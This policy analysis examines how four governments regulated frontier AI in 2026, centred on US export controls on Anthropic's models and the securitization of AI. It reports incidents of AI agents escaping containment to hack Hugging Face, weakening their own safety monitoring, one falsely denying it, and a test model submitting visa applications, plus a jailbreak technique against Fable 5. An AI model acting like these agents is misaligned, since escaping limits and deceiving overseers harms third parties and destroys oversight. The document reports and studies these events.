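| 9 July | OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 to everyone, a day after news that the government had cleared it. |
| Early August | Officials finish the framework for voluntary review. |
| 29 September | Trump announces an accord with AI companies. |
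| 30 November | Anthropic says it is delaying its next model by six weeks. |

### The "supply chain risk" label

Anthropic's dispute with the government began when the company refused to let the US military use its models for domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth responded in late February by announcing that the department would treat Anthropic as a supply chain risk, and the label became official in March, according to Arab News' *Anthropic cuts access to powerful AI models over government ‘national security’ order* (2026).

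Congress created this power to keep out suppliers that an enemy might use to sabotage or spy on military systems, but the dispute with Anthropic was about contract terms. Officials wanted to use its models for "all lawful purposes". According to HSF Kramer, they also proposed new terms that would give the government the same freedom with any AI it buys. Anthropic sued, and the case was still going on in June.

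Labeling Anthropic a security risk is some of the most direct evidence that treating AI as a security issue can crowd out safety measures, because officials used a security power against a company for limiting what its model may do. The Pentagon has a serious argument that elected governments, not companies, should decide how armed forces use their tools within the law. But the government could have bought from another company without applying the label.

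### Executive Order 14409

Trump's June order sets up a voluntary review for AI developers. Under the text in the Federal Register, a developer can ask the government whether a model in development counts as a "covered frontier model", which depends on classified tests of the model's hacking ability. The developer can then give officials access for up to 30 days and work with them to choose the trusted partners who get the model early. The 30 days come before the release to those partners, so the wait for a public release could be longer than 30 days.

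Trump also wrote that nothing in the section on frontier models authorises "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". That statement covers only that section, and a standard clause at the end of the order preserves any power an agency already has by law. The Commerce Department could therefore restrict a model ten days later without formally contradicting the president.

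### Two accounts of a jailbreak

Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same underlying model, but Fable 5 has strong safeguards that block requests for help with hacking. Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards, so Anthropic gave it only to partners who defend computer systems. Jailbreaking Fable 5, or getting around its safeguards, could give the public something closer to Mythos 5. Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and sells it computing power, reported in June that its researchers had found a jailbreak.

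The government's account comes mainly from David Sacks, a Trump adviser and the administration's former AI czar. According to Tom's Hardware, Sacks claimed that officials asked Dario Amodei to fix the flaw or withdraw Fable 5, and that the administration "reluctantly" imposed the controls after Amodei refused. Sacks said the jailbreak made a cyber weapon usable, and he accused Anthropic of putting a consumer product ahead of safety. Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Commerce Department's export control bureau, later told a House committee that the decision "wasn't based on a phone call" from Amazon, according to S&P Global (2026). He said the government had relied on its own evaluation of the risks, and pointed to CAISI as the body that makes such assessments.

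On the day of the order, Anthropic wrote in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that officials had given it no written details. They had described only a narrow technique, which was asking the model to read a particular piece of software and fix the flaws. According to Anthropic, the technique had turned up a few minor flaws that were already known and that other public models could also find. The company added that American and British government testers, among others, had spent thousands of hours attacking the safeguards before release without finding a jailbreak that worked broadly. Someone close to the company told Reuters that the government had approved the launch.

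At the end of June, Anthropic added in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that in one case Fable 5 had also written code showing how to exploit a flaw. Every other model Anthropic tried, including some much weaker ones, could write the same code. Anthropic still trained a new filter that blocks the technique more than 99 per cent of the time but also stops more harmless requests.

Both sides agree that Amazon found a way past the safeguards, but they disagree about how much damage it could do. Anthropic did not respond in its two statements to Sacks's claim that Amodei refused to fix it. The comparison with weaker models is good evidence that Amazon's examples were not dangerous in themselves. The same method might still have worked on harder tasks, and officials who knew Mythos 5's abilities may have feared this, but the Commerce Department has published no evaluation to support that fear. Anthropic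 also reports that CAISI's researchers found both the old and the new safeguards extraordinarily strong. If so, the government's own testers may not have shared the concern that Kessler attributed to the government's assessments.

Nobody had agreed beforehand how bad a jailbreak must be before a developer should withdraw a model. Anthropic has since begun drafting a severity scale with Amazon, Microsoft and Google. It would score a jailbreak on how much it adds to what an attacker can do with existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much work an attack would still need, and how easily someone could obtain the technique. Amazon's finding would probably score low on the first two criteria. But the scale would not have settled the June dispute, because the two sides disagreed about the facts they would have had to score.

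### What the Commerce Department controlled

The legal basis was the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which lets the Commerce Department require licences for technology with both civilian and military uses. The department normally publishes these requirements as rules, but it can also impose one privately by sending a company an "is informed" letter. According to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*, the department has used these letters fairly regularly to stop sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China, often before making a public rule.

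The letter to Anthropic was much broader. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick feared that military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern would use the models, and he threatened "prompt criminal and civil penalties", according to Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). But the licence requirement covered every foreign national in the world, including Anthropic's own employees. HSF Kramer reports that the company had 90 minutes to comply. It could not check its users' nationality in that time, so it cut off everyone.

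*Is Access to Fable an Export?*, a Harvard Law Review analysis of the letter, presents the mismatch as odd. One of the two provisions Lutnick cited concerns military intelligence users from a short list of countries, but he did not explain which military intelligence uses the models made possible. The other lets the department place interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security. One export control expert told Reuters that nobody had used that power before.

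It is also unclear what the department thought Anthropic was exporting. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, distinguishes three possibilities:

- **The weights.** These are the clearest case, since whoever has them has the technology. But users never receive them, so a control on weights would affect only foreign employees who work with them directly. It could shut out some of the researchers needed to fix the safeguards.
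- **The outputs.** Export law covers information necessary to develop or use controlled items, which might include a model's instructions for a cyberattack. This would justify blocking certain answers, and a ban on the whole model only if the filters could not be trusted to block them.
- **Access to the running model.** Lutnick's letter seems to mean this, and it has the weakest support. The rules on deemed exports apply to the "release" of technology, and a user who types a question and reads the answer never sees the technology inside the model.

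The Harvard Law Review analysis gives two further reasons to doubt that access is a release. The department explained in 2016 that potential access to technology does not count as a release, and it has treated cloud computing as a service outside the rules. The government's best reply is distillation, in which a rival asks a model a huge number of questions and trains its own model on the answers. Anthropic itself has accused Chinese developers of doing this. But people can also slowly and imperfectly work out a program's source code from the version they run, and the export rules do not treat giving a foreigner that version as a deemed export.

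Export rules generally exempt software that its maker has published for anyone to use. A developer that releases its model weights openly can therefore avoid a control that would apply to a developer that keeps them on its own servers, even though only the second developer can still withdraw its model.

### How the controls ended

On 26 June, Lutnick wrote that "appropriate safeguards are in place" for certain trusted partners to use Mythos 5. Reddie (2026), in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*, reports that foreign employees of these partners and of Anthropic could also use it. Fable 5 remained unavailable until 30 June, when the Commerce Department withdrew the remaining controls. Lutnick cited a new evaluation of the diversion risks, as quoted in Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*.

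In the same weeks, Anthropic committed to working with the government on "protocols and standards and releases" for the models, according to a 26 June letter from Lutnick reported by Axios. The company then announced that it would give officials earlier access to models and their safeguards, tell them about serious jailbreaks, and provide computing power for government tests. It presented some of this as a continuation of earlier work. Still, an export control aimed at foreign spies seems to have produced more safety testing at home, as supporters of security powers would predict.

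The control also worked poorly as a safety measure because it applied only to foreigners. Americans lost access to the models only because Anthropic could not tell the two groups apart. HSF Kramer notes that Anthropic has since changed its privacy policy to let it collect citizenship data. A similar letter to a company that can check nationality could cut off an Australian hospital from a dangerous model while an American criminal kept using it.

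### GPT-5.6 and the voluntary framework

The White House's cybersecurity and science policy offices asked OpenAI to limit the release of GPT-5.6 shortly before its planned launch. This was the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before launch, according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026). The preview began on 26 June with about 20 companies.

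Accounts of the government's role in choosing those companies differ slightly. OpenAI wrote that it had "shared" their participation with the government. Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026) reported that the government had approved it. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI called the arrangement voluntary, in contrast to Anthropic's. OpenAI also wrote that such a process should not become "the long-term default", because it kept the best tools from users and cyber defenders. The broad release came 13 days later.

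The White House reviewed its finished framework with more than a dozen companies on 4 August but did not publish it. *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost 'open' models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026) reports, citing people familiar with the policy, that the framework covers the top closed models of American developers and exempts open-weight ones. The exemption made some sense in August, when the best open models were less capable, but UK AISI's tests had shown that open models catch up with closed ones at hacking within months. The framework therefore has the same gap as the export rules.

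The officials also had a competitive reason to regulate lightly. Sacks had reacted to the Chinese model Kimi K3 in July by writing, "This is how you lose the AI race", and argued that other countries would ignore American rules if the United States slowed itself down with them. *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reports that on 29 September the vice president praised working with AI companies instead of regulating them. Trump signed an order that day renaming artificial intelligence "super intelligence", and the companies signed an accord to regulate themselves. *Trump Signs Order Renaming AI to 'Super Intelligence'* (Political Wire, 2026), quoting press coverage, calls the accord "morally binding". It added no legal duty, so the government's formal powers were the same in December as in June.

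Anthropic itself decided on 30 November to delay its latest frontier model by six weeks. According to *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026), Amodei said the filters against misuse were not yet good enough for a more capable model. Anthropic also limited its employees' use of the model, which the government's review of releases would not have required. Amodei said the company might wait longer if it was not satisfied by January.

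### Is this de facto licensing?

The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that the government's steps together amount to a licensing regime, though no single step created one. The government sets the standards, influences who gets early access and decides when a company may release a model to the public. Sam Altman called the limited launch of GPT-5.6 "bad news" and wrote that OpenAI was working with the government to reach general availability as fast as it could, which suggests that the company did not feel free to ignore the request to limit the launch.

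A White House official told CNBC that the government does not approve releases and that decisions on their timing and scope "rest entirely with the companies", according to *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026). The denial in Executive Order 14409 supports this account, as does the fact that officials cleared GPT-5.6 within two weeks. Rozenshtein notes reports that the government had no plans to put export controls on other models with similar hacking abilities, which makes the Anthropic order look more like a dispute with one company than part of a general system.

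Kessler's testimony is hard to reconcile with the denial. Asked how the government could make the next developer come forward, Kessler replied that the bureau had "tools at our disposal" to restrict the models of companies that ignored the process in the executive order, and that companies now knew this. That is a warning to companies that might decline a voluntary review. Jessica Ji of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology calls this a system of soft compliance, in which a company cannot realistically refuse once the White House sees a security risk (高 (2026), in *白宫召集AI巨头闭门会，美版AI模型监管框架确定了？*, a report from the Chinese business news outlet Yicai).

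The term "licensing" fits the largest closed developers reasonably well. It fits less well elsewhere because open-weight models are exempt. No company is known to have released a covered model against the government's wishes, and if one did so without consequences, the claim would be much weaker. The term also slightly overstates the protections companies have. Licence applicants usually know the criteria and the deadline and can appeal a refusal, but OpenAI had none of these protections in June.

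That lack matters most if officials act in bad faith. The Center for American Progress accepts that another administration might also have acted against Mythos 5, but fears that a president could approve a model that the president's relatives had invested in and hold back a competitor's. The Defense Department's quarrel with Anthropic makes that fear more plausible. Hegseth welcomed the June order, writing that it showed the Pentagon had been right to remove the company.

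### Courts and Congress

Legion, a legal technology company, sued the government on 23 June because its Canadian teams had lost access to the models. It argued, among other things, that a model and its answers count as "informational materials", which US sanctions law protects from this kind of control. The Commerce Department dropped the controls a week later, so a court may never decide the question.

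Anthropic negotiated instead of suing over the June order, and HSF Kramer suggests that other companies may also get quicker results by negotiating. This is sensible advice for one company, but if every company follows it, the government can keep using a power that courts might strike down.

Members of both parties questioned the department's methods at Kessler's hearing. Gregory Meeks, the committee's senior Democrat, complained that officials were making major policy through private letters to single companies. Kessler confirmed that other departments had not reviewed the June letter and said that no such review was required. The State, Defense and Energy departments all take part in reviewing ordinary export licence applications. A Republican, Bill Huizenga, asked why the bureau had not acted against risky foreign technology in several sectors. It had added nobody to its main export blacklist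 since October 2025, the longest gap since 2008. The bureau was thus making less use of the blacklist, its usual tool for keeping technology from foreign rivals, while it stretched another tool to cover an American company.

Congress could fix the legal weakness in two different ways. The Remote Access Security Act, which the House passed in January 2026, would extend export controls to foreigners who use controlled American technology over the internet. This would give a future letter like Lutnick's a stronger legal basis without requiring officials to test anything or explain their decisions. The Center for American Progress wants Congress to let the executive branch restrict a model temporarily, but only if it discloses the action and courts can review it. The Center regards two bills from the summer, the Frontier Act and the AI Kill Switch Act, as early attempts at this.

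The companies want different laws. Yicai reports that OpenAI favours a national standard that would replace state laws, while Anthropic opposes replacing them with anything weaker and wants mandatory tests. Google prefers voluntary audits checked by an independent body with industry support and federal oversight. Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia have argued against early restrictions on open models. In November Amodei went further than before and proposed that Congress let a federal centre for AI standards, apparently CAISI under a new name, decide when a developer must pause training. House Democratic leader Hakeem Jeffries has said AI regulation will be a top priority for the majority his party won that month.

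### The European Union

The EU's AI Act places legal duties on AI developers without treating the developers as a security threat. Developers of general-purpose models with systemic risk must reduce serious risks, report incidents and protect their models against theft. These duties apply to French developers and to American ones that sell in Europe. They cover accidents as well as attacks, and companies do not need approval before releasing a model.

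Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce the duties. It can demand documents, test a model itself and require a developer to reduce a risk or, if necessary, to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. A company that disobeys faces a fine of up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover or 15 million euros, whichever is higher. Developers of models that were already on the market in August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

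The Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since 27 July 2026, postponed the AI Act's duties for high-risk AI systems. Duties for uses such as hiring and credit decisions now start in December 2027, and those for AI built into products such as medical devices start in August 2028. The Commission had argued that companies needed simpler rules and that the technical standards were not ready. Concern for competitiveness thus delayed the rules that affect the most businesses, while the rules for the most powerful models took effect on time.

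### Japan and Australia

Japan's AI law is mostly about promoting AI. According to White & Case's *Japan's first AI legislation becomes law*, developers must make reasonable efforts to follow its principles and comply with government policies made under it, again with no penalty for refusing. A headquarters made up of the whole cabinet can ask any organisation for cooperation it considers especially necessary. The government's draft budget for 2026 allocated 502.7 billion yen to AI, of which 1.1 billion was for governance and about 90 per cent was for developing Japan's own capabilities.

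A request from the prime minister's headquarters would still influence a Japanese company that hopes for part of that money. But Japanese law forbids officials from punishing a company for declining such guidance, so the system is formally more voluntary than the American one. The act also requires the government to take any legislative steps that AI policy needs, so stricter rules could follow without a change of principle.

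Australia has moved further from its December 2025 plan than Japan has from its law. In July 2026, Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announced the Australian Standards for AI and an Office of AI in his own department. Five days later the government listed its consumer safety priorities, according to Baker McKenzie. The first was a "digital duty of care", under which AI companies would have to design for safety and act against harm before it happens. Albanese's speech addressed jobs, electricity and artists' rights as well as security.

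The Medicare breach came to light two months later. A duty of care towards consumers might not have covered it, since the agent was internal and the victim, a government agency, was not OpenAI's customer. A parliamentary committee on AI had started work in August and was due to report by 30 November, and its remit already covered cyber security and national security. Information Age reported that month that the government was planning a crackdown on AI companies in response to the breach. So far Australia's strictest plans for AI companies have come from concerns about consumers and infrastructure and from one embarrassing incident, and the language of economic security has played little part.

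### One dangerous model in four countries

Suppose a company in each of the four places has just released a closed model, and testers then find that it can break into a well-defended company network by itself. Nobody has yet used it for an attack, and the company does not want to withdraw it. Officials in each place would have these options:

| | Who can stop it | On what ground | How fast | What appeal |
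|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | The Commerce Department, by requiring an export licence | Foreign military or intelligence services might use it | Within hours | The company can apply for a licence. The 2018 act rules out most ordinary court review, so a lawsuit must argue that officials exceeded their powers or violated the Constitution. |
| European Union | The European Commission | Systemic risk under the AI Act, with or without an attacker | Probably weeks or months, because officials would normally ask for information and test first | The EU courts |
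| Japan | Nobody under the AI law. The cabinet's headquarters can ask, and the trade ministry can require a licence for some exports | For the request, the principles of the AI law. For a licence, the risk of military use abroad | A request could go out in a day, but the company may refuse | The company can ignore a request, and can challenge a refused licence in court |
| Australia | Nobody under an AI law. Ministers can ask, and the defence minister can forbid the supply abroad of technology on the country's control list | Security, defence or foreign relations | A request could go out in a day. A ban would be quick only if the model is already on the list | Court review of a ban |

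American officials could act before an attacker had time to use the model, but they would formally be stopping foreigners from using it, and the company would have little chance to show that the tests were wrong. The Commission could act on the danger itself, but it would have to give reasons that a court could check, and anyone in Europe could keep using the model during the weeks that took. A temporary order of the kind Rasser proposes, followed by a published explanation within 30 days, would combine the American speed with something like the European safeguards, but none of the four governments has adopted one.

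## Risks that have no foreign adversary

American officials had to cite a danger from foreign military intelligence to restrict two Anthropic models in June 2026. No foreign government is involved when a chatbot gives a patient bad advice, a hiring program rejects women or an AI agent weakens the system that monitors it. The three views of the economic security frame disagree most about harms like these. If the frame crowds out safety measures, officials who use it would probably neglect them. If it makes strict measures acceptable, officials would probably use security powers against any sufficiently dangerous model, even without a foreign adversary. If it limits cooperation to trusted partners, officials would probably warn their allies about accidents as readily as about attacks.

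### What the security measures cover

The 2026 International AI Safety Report, an international expert review of research, sorts the risks of general-purpose AI into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks, according to IISD's *Expert Report Identifies AI Risks, Recommends Solutions*. "Systemic" here means effects on society as a whole, such as lost jobs, whereas the EU's AI Act uses the word for models powerful enough to cause large-scale harm.

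The table shows which of these risks the four governments address with measures that they justify by national or economic security:

| Risk | Security measures | Other measures |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious use: cyberattacks | US tests of hacking ability and the GOLD EAGLE clearinghouse, Japan's national security tests | EU AI Act |
| Malicious use: biological and chemical weapons | CAISI's tests, US limits on investment in Chinese biological models | EU AI Act |
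| Malicious use: crime | Priority for prosecuting AI-aided cybercrime in the US | Criminal law everywhere |
| Malicious use: influence and manipulation | CAISI's checks for foreign influence in adversaries' models | EU ban on some manipulative AI systems |
| Malfunction: unreliable answers | A requirement for systems that US national security agencies use | EU AI Act, consumer law |
| Malfunction: loss of control | The same US requirement, and Japan's plan where an AI system carries out a cyberattack | EU AI Act |
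| Systemic: lost jobs | None | Japan's AI plan, Australian talks with employers and unions |
| Systemic: less human autonomy | None | EU duty of human oversight for high-risk systems, from December 2027 |

Governments have at least one security measure for every risk that involves a human attacker, only narrow measures for malfunctions, and none for effects on society. The EU and Australia hardly appear in the middle column because their main economic security tool, investment screening, deals with who owns a company rather than what its models do.

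Malfunctions are a significant risk. Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards* (2026) lists invented facts, faulty code and misleading medical advice among the failures of current systems. No combination of existing methods removes them all. AI agents could make the problem worse because people have less chance to step in before a mistake does harm.

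IISD's list has no separate category for discrimination, and none of the four governments' security measures covers it. In the United States, it gets less attention than it did. The US AI Safety Institute counted harm to individual rights among its concerns in 2024, but CAISI's 2025 list of duties does not include it.

### Testing what a model can do

The Congressional Research Service sees an "apparent shift" away from AI safety in Executive Order 14409, which selects models for review by their hacking ability. The Service gives building human values into AI systems as an example of safety, and warns that defining the covered models narrowly could leave gaps.

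Suppose one developer has a model that is very good at hacking but always follows its instructions. Another has a model that is mediocre at hacking but hides its mistakes from the people who check its work. Under the order, officials would review the first model but might never look at the second, because the tests measure what a model can do for an attacker, not whether it tends to deceive its own developer.

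The gap is smaller for the most extreme dangers. A model would probably need to be good at breaking into computers to escape its developer's control, so tests of hacking ability will tend to identify the models most capable of escaping. Officials could then test how those models behave too, but the order does not require them to, and developers take part voluntarily.

### The rogue agents of 2026

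The OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face were taking part in a test of hacking ability. According to OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, the company had reduced their safeguards for the test. The agents got past the controls meant to isolate them and compromised some of OpenAI's research systems as well as Hugging Face's, although nobody had told them to target Hugging Face.

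On 23 July, ABC News' *OpenAI says rogue AI models broke free from human control* (2026) described a system that had escaped its operators and hacked another company on its own. The same day, Fox Business's *White House monitoring after OpenAI models escaped containment* (Revell, 2026) described what the White House was monitoring as a "cybersecurity incident". Both descriptions are accurate, but they suggest different remedies. The victim of a cybersecurity incident repairs its servers and changes its passwords. If the incident is treated as a loss of control, the developer also has to find out why its agents ignored their limits, and other developers need to know whether theirs would do the same.

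By mid-October OpenAI had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving, most of them from May or June. In one disclosure, it said its models had interacted with US government websites in unexpected ways (ABC News, *OpenAI says its models engaged with US government websites*, 2026). Forlini (2026) reported in *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* that the latest cases involved financial, medical and government data. OpenAI rated two of them "critical" but had taken months to find or disclose them.

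On 20 October OpenAI described two more recent cases, in which agents had treated routine instructions as permission to weaken its safety monitoring. One of the agents then falsely denied having done so. OpenAI said this might be harmless over-persistence, but that it had no satisfying explanation. These cases are a harder test for the economic security frame than the Hugging Face attack, because the agents interfered with their own developer's oversight rather than another organisation's computers.

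### How governments answered

The Hugging Face attack led within days to the AI Kill Switch Act, a House bill that would let the Department of Homeland Security stop dangerous models. According to *House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI 'kill switch' bill following OpenAI cyber incident* (2026), from Rep. Ted Lieu's office, developers would have to keep the ability to shut down their most advanced models, and the department would consult the commerce secretary and the director of national intelligence before giving orders. The bill deals directly with loss of control but gives the job to security and trade officials.

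The White House at first worked with companies in private. In *As AI models break free, White House works with firms*, Tucker (2026) reported in early August that lawmakers were criticising the administration's strategy as "ad-hoc". That month the White House finished the framework based on hacking ability.

In October Trump set up the Super Intelligence Force, a task force led by Jay Clayton, the intelligence chief. Trump said its purpose is to ensure that America "continues to lead the World" and to protect the interests of Americans (ABC News, *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton*, 2026). Its members include Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, the main US consumer protection agency. The task force is supposed to consult consumers and religious organisations as well as AI companies.

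Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*, reported that the task force's first case concerned an Anthropic test model that had submitted visa applications. Its leaders then warned all AI companies that they would not tolerate "delayed notification" or "inadequate corrective action". The task force evidently looks at more than hacking, since submitting an application is different from breaking into a computer. Governments may have been more likely to notice this case because they receive visa applications.

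According to Stan, the task force decided at its first official meeting, on 15 October, that the president's science advisers should write a report on the dangers of AI. The report will cover cybersecurity and critical infrastructure, biosecurity, and "model control and accountability". The third subject is the clearest sign that the White House now considers loss of control a problem in itself. Harm to consumers is not among the three subjects, although Ferguson sits on the task force.

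Emil Michael, a senior defence official, is to build a system through which companies give the government early warning of breaches, hacks, jailbreaks and "other issues". An agent that weakened its own monitoring would probably come under "other issues", if the company reported it at all. No new laws or rules were discussed at the meeting. The Frontier Act, which House members proposed in July, would go further by requiring large developers to report catastrophic risks from models they use only internally, according to Representative Trahan's office.

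Australian officials also handled the Medicare breach as a cybersecurity matter, and the country's cyber intelligence agency learned of it about four days before the AI Safety Institute did. This was reasonable, because Services Australia needed to know whether an intruder was still in its systems. But the institute was the body that might have asked what the agent had been trying to do.

The EU and Japan also recognise accidents, and they use the language of security for those that look like attacks. The EU's code of practice counts a model's escape with its own weights as a cybersecurity breach. Japan's plan puts autonomous cyberattacks under national security but a chain of malfunctions under technical risks.

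OpenAI has encouraged this by presenting the Hugging Face attack and other misaligned behaviour as reasons for stronger cybersecurity, and by proposing that governments help defenders get advanced AI. Better defences would have helped Hugging Face. They would also create customers for OpenAI's models, but would not by themselves make those models less likely to ignore their limits.

### Loss of control in security documents

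American security policy addressed loss of control before the summer's incidents, first through President Biden's rule requiring companies to report self-copying tests. On 5 June 2026, Trump issued a memorandum on AI for national security. According to the Congressional Research Service, it requires national security agencies to ensure that the systems they adopt are "reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable". Armed forces have reason to want this, since a commander cannot use a system that disobeys orders. But the requirement protects only the government's own users, not a hospital that buys a similar model.

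Campaigners have used the security label deliberately. Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) wants Congress to leave the states free to pass most AI laws. ARI's *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance* makes exceptions for cybersecurity, weapons (such as biological and nuclear weapons), and loss of control, which it describes as having "a clear national security nexus". The label helps justify a strong federal role in preventing loss of control. It also implies that discrimination and consumer harm are matters for the states, which have less power over the largest companies.

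*A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI*, the unsigned American proposal of November 2026, likewise includes loss of control in its hazard levels. It justifies acting now by citing a "string of near misses", none of which was an attack by a foreign power. The government would check the levels against real incidents, so those involving rogue agents in 2026 could influence them. The proposal is not government policy, but it suggests that people who want to regulate AI as a weapon now see accidents as part of the danger.

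The same month, *Qiushi*, the Chinese Communist Party's theory journal, published an essay on the practical challenges of governing AI globally. It warned that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints and that an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself, could threaten human survival. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment, a US think tank, called this the strongest language on existential risk yet from an outlet this authoritative.

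In securitization theory's terms, the essay makes humanity the thing to be protected, so the danger has no national enemy. The essay is a warning rather than a policy, and Chinese leaders have an interest in appearing more responsible than Washington. Still, party officials who read it will find it harder to dismiss loss of control as an American excuse for holding China back.

### Consumers and children

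Governments have dealt with most everyday harms outside security policy. The list of consumer safety priorities that Australia published in July 2026 has five items, as Baker McKenzie reports. Besides the digital duty of care, the government wants to:

- update privacy law for services that use AI;
- make AI safer in the workplace;
- check whether consumer law can deal with AI agents that shop for people, and with retailers that set prices by monitoring customers;
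- regulate automated decisions by federal agencies.

None of these depends on a rival country. In a speech that month, Prime Minister Albanese also called AI a "critical and urgent innovation priority" for defence and national security. The government can evidently pursue both aims at once, though the items on the list are still plans, not laws.

The EU has gone further with a ban on "nudification" apps, which turn photographs of people into fake nude images. The ban took effect on 2 December 2026 and also covers AI-generated images of child sexual abuse. The EU acted quickly on these everyday harms, but the same amendment, the Digital Omnibus, postponed the AI Act's duties for systems used in hiring and credit decisions, which are the EU's main protection against discrimination by AI.

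Cost probably explains much of the difference. Few European companies would lose anything from a ban on nudification apps, while banks and employers across the continent have to prepare for the high-risk rules. It is also obvious who does wrong and who is harmed when someone uses a nudification app, but a rejected job applicant may never learn that a program was biased. Neither explanation has much to do with security, and concern about competitiveness did more than fear of a rival to delay the rules on discrimination.

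Even some safety campaigners rank these harms lower when they address Congress. On 16 September, ARI (2026) and other groups wrote to Senate leaders to ask for binding standards and independent audits as a minimum, citing the summer's incidents and national security. They listed child safety rules for chatbots only among the further measures that deserved attention, although one signatory, Common Sense Media, campaigns on children's use of media.

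On this evidence, a security frame still covers some risks that have no foreign adversary. Officials treat loss of control as a security risk when an AI agent behaves like a hacker, interferes with a government or might disobey a soldier. They leave out discrimination and bad advice, which usually harm people one at a time and give no rival an advantage. This fits the view that a security focus crowds out attention to consumer harms. It also fits the view that security makes strict measures acceptable for the most dramatic accidents, although the American response to those accidents has so far been warnings and a planned report.

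How officials justify treating a risk as a security issue also affects what they do about it. A government that treats a rogue AI agent as an intruder will want faster reports and stronger defences. It has less reason to ask how the developer trained the agent, or to worry about one that misleads its supervisors without breaking into anything.

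## Whether the frame, events or interests explain the measures

All three views assume that seeing AI as a strategic asset changes what officials do about its dangers. A sceptic would reply that officials react to alarming events and lobbying, then describe their decisions in security terms afterwards. If so, governments would have adopted much the same measures however they framed AI.

### The sceptic's case

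People can use security language to argue for very different measures. In Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, Samm Sacks of the think tank New America describes an "open secret" in Washington: "attach the word China to anything and you can get it done". Rasser used competition with China to argue for a federal agency that could restrict models, while David Sacks, Trump's former AI czar, used it to argue against even a voluntary review. We therefore can't tell which measures someone wants just because they talk about China.

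Anton Leicht's *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy of AI Securitisation* made a related argument in March 2025. It responded to *Superintelligence Strategy*, an essay that expected great powers to threaten sabotage against each other's most dangerous AI projects. Alexandr Wang, one of the essay's three authors, ran a company that had recently won a large defence contract. Leicht uses "securitisation" in a simpler sense than the Copenhagen School does, to mean that decisions about AI move from civilian and commercial circles to the security agencies.

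Leicht saw little sign of this in early 2025. Private investors were paying for American progress in AI, the United States was ahead, and the people in Trump's coalition who cared most about AI wanted the government to keep out. Even when Trump presented Stargate, a $500 billion private investment in computing for OpenAI, he talked almost entirely about civilian benefits and risks.

Many people still predicted that the security agencies would soon take over, and Leicht thinks this was partly because those making the prediction stood to gain. Leading developers would be safer from new competitors that can't meet strict security requirements, and defence companies would win contracts. Safety campaigners might persuade Republicans, who would never regulate a commercial technology, to regulate a "strategic" one. Other people then rewrite their proposals to suit the expected future, which helps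 to bring it about.

Leicht argued that interests explain who starts talking about security, but also that this talk changes what everyone else proposes, so the framing still has an effect. Leicht also allowed that "some external shock" could overcome the barriers. The essay appeared more than a year before the US restrictions of June 2026, so it can't be evidence about them, but it did describe the conditions under which they came.

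### The United States before and after Mythos

The American security frame was already strong in 2025. Trump made AI dominance national policy in January, and the Action Plan repeated the goal in July. Yet the government put no binding limit on any American company's model that year. It wasn't even enforcing the Biden administration's export controls on models, according to Chris McGuire, a former State Department and White House official. The frame alone was evidently not enough to produce strict measures.

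In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and restricted access to it because of its hacking ability. The US Treasury secretary and the chair of the Federal Reserve reportedly called in the heads of major banks that month to discuss it, according to Information Age's *Claude Mythos AI spurs cyber warnings for Australian firms*. *Tech billionaires convinced Trump to back off an AI executive order* (Kahn 2026), drawing on press accounts, reports that by late May the White House had also stopped Anthropic from giving more companies access. McGuire, interviewed in *Emergency Pod* (Schneider 2026), said the release had caused "a sea change in Washington on AI policy".

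This sequence supports the sceptic, since policy changed after a new model appeared, while the frame stayed the same. It doesn't show that the frame was irrelevant, because officials who had spent a year describing AI as the key to national power may have been quicker to see Mythos as a threat. Nobody can observe how they would have reacted without that belief.

### The order Trump did not sign

On 21 May 2026 Trump was due to sign an order setting up a voluntary review of frontier models, but the White House called off the ceremony about three hours beforehand. Trump told reporters that he thought the order "gets in the way" of the American lead over China and everyone else, and that it "could have been a blocker", according to Insurance Journal's *Trump Postpones Signing AI Security Order Over Parts He Disliked* (2026).

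The draft order was very mild. According to a leaked copy described in *AI Governance by Phone Call* (Frazier and Rozenshtein, 2026), developers could choose to give the government a model up to 90 days before release, and the text already denied creating a licensing requirement, as did the order Trump later signed. Sacks phoned Trump that morning and reportedly warned that a voluntary system could become de facto licensing, slow American companies and give China the lead. Axios' *Anti-"doomer" feedback derails Trump's AI executive order* (2026) reports that Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg, whose companies also build leading models, spoke to Trump in the same hours. One of Axios' sources gave a simpler explanation, that Trump "just hates regulation". Anthropic and OpenAI had both indicated support for the order.

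The episode is the best single piece of evidence for the view that the economic security frame crowds out safety measures. The president said publicly that he was holding back a safety measure because of the race with China, though the leading developers were willing to accept it.

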